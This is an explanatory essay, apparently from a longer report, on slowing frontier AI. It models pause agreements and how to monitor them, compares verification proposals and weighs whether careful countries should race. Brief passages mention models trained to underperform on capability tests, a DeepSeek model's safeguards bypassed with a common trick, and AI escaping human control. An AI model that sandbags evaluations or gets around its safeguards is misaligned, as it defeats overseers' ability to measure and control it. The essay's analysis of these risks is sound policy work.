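Rivals that distrust each other can still keep an agreement to slow down if each expects to lose more from a renewed race than it could gain by cheating, and if each can catch the other cheating in time to respond. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, the time to respond shrinks as computing power grows, and after about 19 months the agreement is no longer worthwhile. The 19-month figure depends on values that nobody has measured, but the reasoning behind it helps in judging proposed agreements.

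### When shared danger is enough

In Gan's model of three labs, a voluntary pledge fails because each lab gains by speeding up. The outcome can change if firms see and react to what their rivals do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at full speed until each chooses to stop for good. Pushing the frontier forward creates the danger, so the danger ends once both have stopped. A disaster would end both firms' profits.

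Suppose two rival firms are at the same level, and advancing alone would raise either firm's profits by 3% a month. Each firm gains by continuing while the hazard is below 3% a month and should stop once it is higher. A firm that stops at that point therefore knows that its rival will see this and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh proved that neither firm goes past this point if they see each other's decisions immediately and each knows the other is rational. The firms may still take a great deal of risk before they reach it, because they count only their own profits.

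Stopping is less attractive when firms take longer to notice that a rival has stopped. Until the rival notices, the firm that stops first loses business to it, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, even though both would prefer to stop.

Faster news of a rival's stop can also keep firms from stopping when trust is low. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm believes there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. Racing has a 63% chance of ending in disaster within one unit of time, taken here as a year for illustration. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, the firms can still both stop on an agreed date, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, each prefers to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped, so neither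 stops. If it takes less than seven months, a firm can be willing to stop first and let its rival follow.

In Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down, pause and restart. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and the danger begins when the most capable AI gets ahead of it. Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20% a year, that a rival doing the same lowers them by 12%, and that safety research can keep up with development at half that speed. If the hazard is constant once AI is ahead of safety research, there are three possible outcomes.

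- **Below 4% a year, the firms race.** Each gains half of 20 − 12, or 4% a year, when both go at full speed instead of half speed, and this is more than the danger costs them.
- **Between 4% and 10%, they may race or pace.** Each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.
- **Above 10%, a permanent race cannot last.** A leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

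Hidden progress makes the middle case harder to sustain. If rivals see only the models a firm releases, the firm can speed up in secret and build a lead before they respond. With the same numbers and a 10% annual discount rate, the paper's formula implies that firms can keep pacing at a hazard of 4.5% only if they release models within about 17 months of developing them. At a hazard of 4.1%, the limit is about three months.

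Holding models back, as in Anthropic's pause on general releases, makes it harder for competitors to tell whether a company is really slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could work inside the companies and report on unreleased models.

### Gan's agreement game

Gan applied similar reasoning to two countries that agree to stop making AI more capable while they continue safety research. Either can break the agreement by advancing in secret. The table shows what each choice is worth to a country in Gan's main example.

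| A country's choice | Its rival pauses | Its rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan calculated these values from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the future is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one of them breaks out alone. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2, and advancing lowers it by 0.8. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

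Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing no matter what its rival does, so both end up with a payoff of 1.0 instead of 2.5. Monitoring can prevent this.

1. **Deterring a secret advance.** A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and restarts its own programme. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery is at least (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.
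2. **Paying for the inspections.** Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race to each country, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

Inspectors must detect cheating within the response window, the time before a secret advance becomes decisive. For the follower, Gan sets this window equal to the time the follower needs to catch up. If the window is halved, inspections must be twice as intensive to have the same chance of detecting cheating, which doubles their cost.

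The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. The leader's visible advantage stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more computing power and catches up faster.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Is it worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
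| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the window is 6.89 months long, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

An agreement matters mainly because it allows a longer pause. In Gan's simulations, a race between the two countries carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. A 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces this to 29%, and the same pause by both countries reduces it to 27%. The leader cannot pause alone for more than a year without being overtaken, but if both countries pause for 24 months, the risk falls to 7%. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes the takeoff period. If the other country continues until it has also completed that period, the 24-month pause leaves a 79% risk.

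### What moves the date

If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would remain worthwhile until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, but if it cost twice as much, the countries would never begin the pause. If a country needed two months to restart its programme after discovering cheating, cooperation would stop being worthwhile at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

The countries can also make cooperation more valuable by agreeing to do equal amounts of safety research. In Gan's simulations, this lowers the risk during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game reduces the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

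Agreements between more equal rivals are harder to keep. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. That is too quick for an agreement to start at the original monitoring cost, but one could start at half that cost. Cheap monitoring is therefore even more important if China's own research is stronger than Gan assumes.

Several other assumptions favour the agreement. The leader's response window stays at 12 months in the main example. If it shrank as computing power grew, the limit could fall to month 12.4. Inspectors never raise false alarms, and inspections cost money but reveal no military or commercial secrets. The minimum level of monitoring lets 68% of secret advances succeed. That level makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a government might want much better protection. Keeping the chance of success below 10%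 would take about six times as much monitoring at the start, more than three times what the countries would be willing to pay for.

Gan may make the agreement look too fragile by assuming that a breakout is decisive once the follower passes the paused leader, even though the leader can later regain its lead in the simulations. The agreement would be easier to keep if a temporary lead were worth little.

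Greater danger can make an agreement harder to enforce. At the risk levels in Gan's simulations, a race is so likely to end in catastrophe that the leader would stay paused even if the follower cheated. The follower would know this, so the leader's threat to restart would not deter it. Six months of safety research would reduce the danger of a race enough to make the threat believable, but the agreement would then be worthwhile only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

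### Rules for American companies

The simplest way to slow several rivals at once is for their government to require it. In August, the AI Futures Project proposed a sequence of rules for American companies, which could begin with a temporary ban on making frontier models more capable.

The next step would divide up each company's computing power. At least 70% would go to serving customers and 25% to safety research, which leaves 5% for making AI more capable. Regulators may find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code. If a company disguised capability research as safety work, its competitors could then use what it published. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests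 starting with a 5% share for safety and raising it if the arrangement works.

Auditors with the same access as employees would check how companies used their chips. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data. Otherwise, a company could outsource some of its research to a customer.

Alternatively, companies could use only AI models that finished training at least nine months earlier for their research. Auditors would then need to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. The final option is to cap each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors. This would reward a company for choosing a safer design, whereas a limit on computing power would not. But it would give assessors a lot of discretion, which a government could abuse to punish a company it disliked. Limits on computing power are harder to misuse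 because they apply the same percentages to everyone.

Foreign competition changes which rule looks best. Gan estimates that if a follower races at full speed, a risk ceiling would raise the global risk of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, and an age limit on research models would raise it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mainly late in the takeoff period. In Gan's estimate, the risk would fall to 41% if the government fixed capability research at 5% of computing power and safety research at 25%, which is a good reason to start with rules on how computing power is allocated.

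The AI Futures Project argues that rules slowing American AI development need not give China the lead, because the United States could speed up again if China was about to overtake it. China might also adopt similar rules for its own safety. If it did not, the American rules could gain only about a year, so the project would prefer an international agreement as soon as one is possible.

### A deal between the United States and China

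Plan A, the main scenario in *AI 2040*, describes an agreement between rivals to slow down. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains how two governments that expect each other to cheat could still make a deal.

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and only a few factories can make.
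2. They find the existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project expects to find 98.5% of them.
3. They move these chips to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can check what the other is doing.
4. They raise a shared limit on AI capability together, and pause in the mid-2030s when AI is about as able as the best human experts. They then use this AI for several years of safety research.

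Each country would still regulate its own companies. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the first inspection equipment would cost less than $10 billion. Alexander expects the technology to take one or two years to prepare, so a government that waited for an emergency before paying for it might be too late.

Alexander thinks China might accept because it is behind and the deal would guarantee it a tie. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts this because China already leads in batteries, robots and electricity generation, and may not believe that being eight months behind in AI will ruin it. One of the scenario's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but both countries have to want a deal at the same time.

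The post also objects that Plan A gives the countries no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company discovers how to make AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban this and Chinese ones do not, so the two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree. The author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, and that even this arrangement would be better than no deal. Still, Gan's game suggests the gap is serious. Whether a country cheats depends partly on how it expects its rival to react if the cheating is discovered, and that is hard to predict if nobody has settled what counts as cheating.

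### What happens if the deal breaks down

Plan A allows computing power to keep growing, so if it collapsed, the race that followed would be much faster than one today. To deter cheating, the United States and China would each put their data centres where the other could destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other country kept sending them coded permission to continue.

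Forethought doubts that threatening to destroy a cheating country's data centres would work. A violation might take days to detect, and by then the cheater could have copied its new AI elsewhere. The country enforcing the agreement would also have to attack knowing it would lose its own data centres. For the threat to last, it would have to cover chip factories and robots, which by then would make up much of the economy. The fear of retaliation that stops nuclear powers from attacking each other could also stop a government from punishing a country that had broken the AI agreement.

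A government could also attack by mistake. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree for weeks about whether an AI project had become dangerous. Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a country with exposed data centres may feel pressure to act before it loses them.

Forethought would rather stop building chips and data centres and let AI improve slowly through better software. This would leave less unused computing power for a sudden race. It would also stop the response window from shrinking in Gan's model, at least while the countries could keep their stock of chips constant. However, software is easier to steal than a data centre, and improving AI through software may make its reasoning harder for people to follow. Forethought argues for trying this first because a government can add chips later much more easily than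 it can persuade companies to destroy them.

Plan A would also help China catch up. Forethought reports that the United States would have ten times as much computing power as China before the deal, but less than twice as much by 2040. China could also use all the published research. If the deal then collapsed and neither side destroyed the other's chips, the United States would start the new race in a weaker position than it is in now. Forethought still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would increase the risk of Chinese domination.

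### A longer halt

Some researchers want the world to stop before AI reaches the level at which Plan A would pause. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval. Anyone with more than 16 leading AI chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 such chips cost about $500,000.

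The halt could last for decades. Governments would lift it only when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous, for example after alignment researchers had been successful for years. People could keep using existing AI and build safe systems for particular tasks, such as driving.

The treaty would also ban some AI research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the calculations needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 calculations to train today would take 10^22 in just over four years, and a developer could then train it without approval.

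Covert projects could use the same improvements. If governments failed to find 1.5% of the world's chips, after four years those chips could do as much as the whole original stock could at the start. Alexander reports an estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage under Plan A, but this depends on the plan succeeding in slowing algorithmic progress. Plan A would require companies to publish their research, so that outsiders could spot dangerous methods and regulators could ban them. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan argued that researchers would probably publish a method efficient enough to make dangerous AI on modest hardware. Kokotajlo said he was open to stricter limits, but worried that restricting what researchers could say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out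 that if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could use it in secret.

Scher and colleagues' treaty is probably safer against hidden projects, but it would require governments to give up more and to police what scientists study. They accept that it would mean giving up the American lead and some benefits of AI, and that governments lacked the political will for it. The treaty would also become harder to enforce over time because it mainly restricts training. They warn that once AI can do much of the work of building better AI, governments would also have to control how people use existing models. According to Amodei, AI had already begun to speed up AI development by September 2026.

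Both agreements would give governments considerable power. Under Plan A, inspectors could read much of what people and businesses asked AI to do, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that governments could drop the plan's privacy protections while keeping its monitoring. The scenario's author replied that surveillance would be worse without a deal, and that the plan could work with more private use. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that a race could leave control of superintelligence with perhaps one to ten people. These arguments show that a race also threatens freedom, but they leave open who would stop two governments that both wanted to spy on their citizens. Inspectors who only measured how much computing power went to training would need to see much less than inspectors who read people's requests.

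### Gaining time by sabotage

A country could try to slow a rival without an agreement, for instance by hacking the rival's data centres or threatening to destroy them. If both countries could do this, each might hold back for fear of provoking the other. Lifland expected American sabotage to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much less than a verified slowdown would.

Sabotage requires much of the same information as an agreement, because a country must find a project before it can disable it. Sabotage also gives the rival a reason to hide its next data centre and end any cooperation on safety. Scher and colleagues would use it only after diplomacy and sanctions, against a country or group that was secretly building superintelligence. Sabotage is more likely to work in that case, because many countries would already have agreed on what was forbidden.

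### What exists so far

By the end of 2026, nobody had agreed to a limit on how fast AI may advance. In the July letter, which had 1,386 signatures by September, employees of AI companies asked for the tools needed to slow AI development, but not for a slowdown itself. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has recommended that American officials use their existing talks with China to prepare ways to verify an agreement. The two countries also have a hotline for AI incidents, which could help them avoid mistaking an accident for an attack but does not let either side check what the other is training.

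Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The Accord sets no speed limit and includes no Chinese developers. But if the auditors get enough access, they could gain the experience needed to enforce a limit later.

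The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Disclosure and independent checks would make a slowdown easier to verify, but governments would still have to agree to one.

OpenAI came closer to proposing a limit. The Next Web reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the company's founders, wanted AI developers to agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Jakub Pachocki suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity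 of 8.

In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity was a poor basis for a limit because it doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable and developers could easily manipulate it. Such a limit would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at a task such as hacking without making it better at predicting text.

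Kaplan's objection is strong, because a limit that companies can meet while building more dangerous systems would give false reassurance. The AI Futures Project suggests combining many tests, some private, and giving auditors access to unreleased models. A company might still train its AI to do badly on the tests, but auditors could try to expose this by giving the model extra training on the same tasks. Limiting the computing power used for research would be easier to check. Regulators would still need to measure capability, though, because they would have to tighten the limit whenever better algorithms let companies do more with the same chips.

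## Should a careful developer or country race to stay ahead?

Racing by a careful developer or country makes the world safer only if it raises their chance of winning enough to outweigh the extra danger of going faster. People who worry about AI disagree about whether it does. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a debate over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to keep the most responsible ones in the lead.

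Racing here means trying to build more capable AI sooner than one otherwise would, to gain or keep a lead. A country can also lengthen its lead by slowing its rival down, for example with export controls on chips. Some arguments for staying ahead support export controls much better than they support racing.

### The case for staying ahead

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should compete fiercely to reach superintelligence first. He feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. He also thought a lead would help with safety, writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). When AI began to improve itself rapidly, the leader could use part of its lead to work on alignment, while a country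 only weeks ahead would have to choose between safety and staying ahead. The United States could then, he argued, use its strong position to negotiate international safety rules.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a more recent case for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI may remove that need. AI can also give a military advantage within weeks. For example, if a Chinese company had built Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have been the first to use its hacking abilities.

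Anthropic also argues that a close race is bad for safety, because companies feel pressure to release models without enough precautions and governments hesitate to regulate. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but expects those talks to go best when the United States is well ahead.

Most of Anthropic's plan is to slow China down. It wants governments to stop chip smuggling, prevent Chinese companies from using restricted chips in foreign data centres, and deter distillation. Chhabra had already told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic also wants democracies to adopt AI faster and sell more of it abroad. It denies that the competition has a finish line, which makes sprinting less attractive because a country that sprints ahead would have to keep sprinting.

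By September, Amodei was arguing that American companies should slow down as well. He wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but building it too fast would be reckless. His plan combines slower development in democracies with continued export controls, so that the United States has room to slow down. In November, he added that well-built AI would be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

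### The "race to the top"

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which the company tries to show that responsible practices are possible and let market pressure spread them. Competitors can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they may copy its practices to avoid losing staff to it. Anthropic also publishes analyses of the risks to help the public and governments oversee the whole industry. Amodei wrote that the strategy "does not mean rushing to build safe AI" before others build unsafe AI.

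A company following this strategy can do some good even if it isn't in the lead, but Aschenbrenner's plan fails if the careful country loses the race, because that country can no longer set the terms of an agreement or decide when to slow down.

Some evidence suggests that companies copy each other's safety practices. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Amodei noted that the White House Accord later recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Anthropic may not have caused the other companies' frameworks or the Accord's recommendations, since governments and researchers were asking for much the same things.

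Companies can also copy each other's looser rules. By 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors did, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not. The race to the top probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice or that attract staff and customers. It is less likely to spread practices that could cause a company to fall behind, such as long delays.

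### When is racing worth the risk?

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a careful country and a less careful rival are equally likely to build dangerous AI first. If the chance of disaster is 20% when the careful country wins and 50% when the rival does, the overall risk is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50% = 35%.

Racing would raise the careful country's chance of winning to 75%. If nothing else changed, the risk would fall to 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 50% = 27.5%. But racing also leaves less time for safety work. Suppose it adds the same number of percentage points to the risk whoever wins. Racing then makes the world safer only if it adds fewer than 7.5 points. In general,

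break-even extra risk = increase in the chance of winning × (risk if the rival wins − risk if the careful party wins).

The table shows how the break-even point changes with the other numbers, which are also invented.

| Situation | Risk if the careful party wins | Risk if the rival wins | Increase in the chance of winning | Break-even extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 20% | 50% | 25 points | 7.5 points |
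| Alignment is very hard | 85% | 95% | 25 points | 2.5 points |
| Alignment is easy | 1% | 5% | 25 points | 1 point |
| The rival speeds up in response | 20% | 50% | 5 points | 1.5 points |
| Racing almost guarantees victory | 20% | 50% | 45 points | 13.5 points |

Racing is easiest to justify when alignment is moderately difficult, because even a careful winner will probably fail if alignment is very hard, and even a careless one will probably succeed if it is easy.

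Nobody knows how much more dangerous a Chinese victory would be. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results from safety tests as of last year. It also cites a US government finding that one DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence that some Chinese models are easier to misuse, but much weaker evidence about which country's systems are more likely to escape human control, because a model that refuses criminals' requests may still be misaligned.

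The extra danger from going faster is probably the most important disputed number. Lifland puts the risk of takeover 15 percentage points higher when the leading company races than when it is willing to slow down, and Greenblatt puts it 25 points higher, though not all of the difference comes from speed. In the main example, if racing added 15 points of risk, the careful country would break even only if racing guaranteed it would win, and if racing added 25 points, the country would be worse off even with a guaranteed win.

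The calculation favours racing more if the winner uses its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped. If this halved the careful country's own risk from 20% to 10%, the break-even point would rise from 7.5 to 15 points. A leader that always finds a reason not to slow down would get none of this benefit, so the case for racing depends heavily on whether the leader has decided when it will slow down and whether anyone can hold it to that decision.

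### Racing shortens everyone's time

A leader that speeds up also speeds up its followers, because they learn from its work. In the earlier example based on Gan's equation, the leader had a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve.

Suppose the leader speeds up from 16.7 units a month to 20. The gap eventually grows from 100 units to about 125, at which point the follower is also moving at 20 units a month. The raw lead is then only 6.2 months and the catch-up time 13.3 months. If dangerous AI is 600 units away, the leader will now reach it in 30 months instead of 36, which leaves the world six fewer months to prepare in return for little more than one extra month of catch-up time for the leader.

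Supporters of racing can reply that the extra month may be worth more than the six lost ones, because it comes when AI can do much of the safety research and a careful leader decides how to use it. That is reasonable if the leader does stop and AI turns out to be good at safety research. But better security and export controls could also lengthen the catch-up time without bringing the danger closer.

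Rendall and colleagues expect a race to harm safety in other ways. It would draw money and staff away from safety research and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. Greater secrecy would also leave the public less able to debate the risks.

### Do leads last?

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, criticises the belief that countries should give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and argues that permanently giving up safety for such a short-lived advantage makes no sense.

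A shrinking percentage gap in test scores is weak evidence about how long leads last, because scores bunch together as models approach the maximum. Chinese developers usually matched a given American model within months, but by then American companies had built better ones. A lead can therefore last for years if the leader keeps improving its models. Such a lead helps a country that wants to stay ahead, but not one that wants to stop for two years to work on safety.

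Anthropic thinks the American lead could grow. It cites an analysis that China's Huawei will produce only 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. If Chinese developers also lost access to smuggled chips and distillation, a lead of a year or more would be plausible. But most of the extra time would come from China slowing down, which gives American companies little reason to speed up.

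Abiri also doubts that abolishing safety rules would make a country much faster. Abiri says companies find clear rules easier to plan around, and cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. This argument may well apply to rules on testing and disclosure, but it is harder to believe about a 60-day wait before developers may use a new model for research, because that rule is meant to slow them down.

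### War and concentrated power

A lead long enough for a great deal of safety work may also frighten the rival. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman described this problem in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). The case for racing is strongest if governments know that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. But a rival government that knew this might attack or sabotage the leader's programme before it could finish.

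Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a rival would go to war. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the whole AI programme, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. However, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself rapidly. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

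Rendall and colleagues also worry that a race would push countries to automate more of their military decisions, perhaps including the decision to launch nuclear weapons. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two countries could each believe it was stronger and would win a war.

The political scientist James Fearon is less worried, because he thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even from superintelligence. If he is right, a country that lost the race could still deter the winner, so it would have less reason to start a war. But the United States would also have less to fear from losing. Anyone who dismisses the danger of war on these grounds cannot consistently argue that the United States must win because superintelligence would make China's victory irreversible.

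A long lead could also threaten freedom inside the winning country. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. Anthropic's argument about repression applies here, because AI could replace human enforcers in any country. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Amodei himself portrays the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of tyranny. Elections, courts and rival companies give a democracy better protection, but a government or company with AI far beyond everyone else's might be able to get around them.

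These dangers can change whether racing is worthwhile. To add them to the main example, count an AI disaster as 100 points of harm.

- **A harmful rival victory.** Suppose that rule by the rival is 40 points of harm even without an AI disaster. The expected harm from its victory is then 50 + 0.5 × 40 = 70 points.
- **A mostly free winner.** If the careful country's victory leads to abuses worth 10 points, its expected harm is 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 28 points. The difference is 42 points, and racing is worthwhile if it adds less than a quarter of this, or 10.5 points.
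- **An abusive winner.** If those abuses are also worth 40 points, the expected harm is 52 points and the break-even point falls to 4.5.

A democracy with strong controls on its own government and AI companies therefore has a better case for racing than one without them.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that officials who could not bear to fall behind might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. In the example, someone who considered any victory by the rival as bad as an AI disaster would accept up to 20 extra percentage points of risk to race. If officials on both sides thought this way, each would race to stop the other from winning, and the risk to everyone would be far higher than if neither had raced.

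### Is China racing?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it could make cooperation harder and encourage governments to neglect safety. In later work that Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

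Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which would be odd in a race for global dominance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces much of the race story to American policymakers and think tanks who believe that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. Technology companies, which stand to gain from lighter regulation, have promoted the story too.

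Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars that the Chinese government has put into AI and chips, and to its military's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This shows that China wants a strong AI industry and military AI, but not that its leaders are trying to build superintelligence before anyone else.

Even if China has no national plan to win, a Chinese company could build a dangerous system, so the lead-time window would still matter. But American racing is much riskier if China is only trying to keep up, because it might lead a government that had been content to follow a few months behind to decide that it had to win.

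### Can competitors choose not to race?

In *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), the researcher Katja Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. They can all reach it if they walk carefully, but if one person sprints because someone else might, the ice may break under everyone. A country that builds more weapons in an ordinary arms race is at least better armed, while one that races to build AI may only bring forward a disaster that kills its own people too.

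The main example can show when Grace is right. Suppose now that either country can race. A country that races alone raises its chance of winning by 25 points, but if both race, their chances stay equal. Each country that races adds either 6 or 10 points to the overall risk.

| Who races | Overall risk if each racer adds 6 points | Overall risk if each racer adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 35% | 35% |
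| Only the careful country | 33.5% | 37.5% |
| Only the rival | 48.5% | 52.5% |
| Both | 47% | 55% |

If each racer adds 6 percentage points to the risk, the careful country reduces the risk by racing, whatever its rival does. But the rival may believe it is the careful one and reason the same way. Both would then race, and the risk would be 47% instead of 35%. If each racer adds 10 points, the careful country should hold back even if it knows its rival is racing.

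Grace's argument helps answer the common reply that one country has to race because others will. That reply is correct only if racing improves a country's chances enough to make up for the danger it adds. But the argument persuades only people who recognise the danger. A company that thinks the danger is small will race, and Karnofsky doubts that most AI companies wish they could slow down.

A careful country can also make its rival safer. In the main example, sharing safety methods that lowered the rival's risk from 50% to 35% would cut the overall risk to 27.5%. Racing could cut the risk by as much only if it added no danger. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country benefits if its rival loses control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing works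 less well if the rival ignores the methods, or if they also help it build more powerful AI.

### What would slowing down cost?

Slowing down would delay the benefits of AI as well as its dangers. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered this cost in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone alive today will eventually die. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he found that they should often accept a high risk of catastrophe in return for much longer and better lives. Under many assumptions, the best plan was to approach superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also warned that a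 badly run pause could do more harm than good.

A rough calculation shows how much the starting risk matters. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the world's population. Suppose, extremely generously, that superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths. If we count only deaths among people now alive, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

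If the risk is as high as the AI Futures Project believes, a well-used year of delay could easily pass this test. But if the risk is only 2%, even eliminating it would justify less than three years of delay. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, however, each year of delay would need to lower the risk by only 0.07 percentage points.

People who also care about future generations should accept much longer delays. Bostrom himself calculated in 2003 that, if all possible future people count equally, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The two results differ mostly because they count different people's lives, and better forecasts of AI will not settle whose lives should count. Both calculations leave out ordinary political choices, such as using today's AI for medical research while delaying more capable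 models.

Slowing down is less useful if rapid self-improvement is far away. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that research becomes harder as people use up the easier ideas, and that a single slow step can hold up the rest. For example, even if AI can design better chips in a day, a factory may still take months to make them. Rendall and colleagues report that researchers in a 2023 survey were divided. Just over half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

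Doubts about self-improvement also weaken the case for racing. If AI improves gradually, a country seven months behind will probably have time to respond to whatever the leader builds, so losing first place would be much less dangerous. Evidence that self-improvement has begun persuaded Amodei to slow down, but someone mainly afraid of China could use the same evidence to argue for speeding up.

### Is Anthropic racing?

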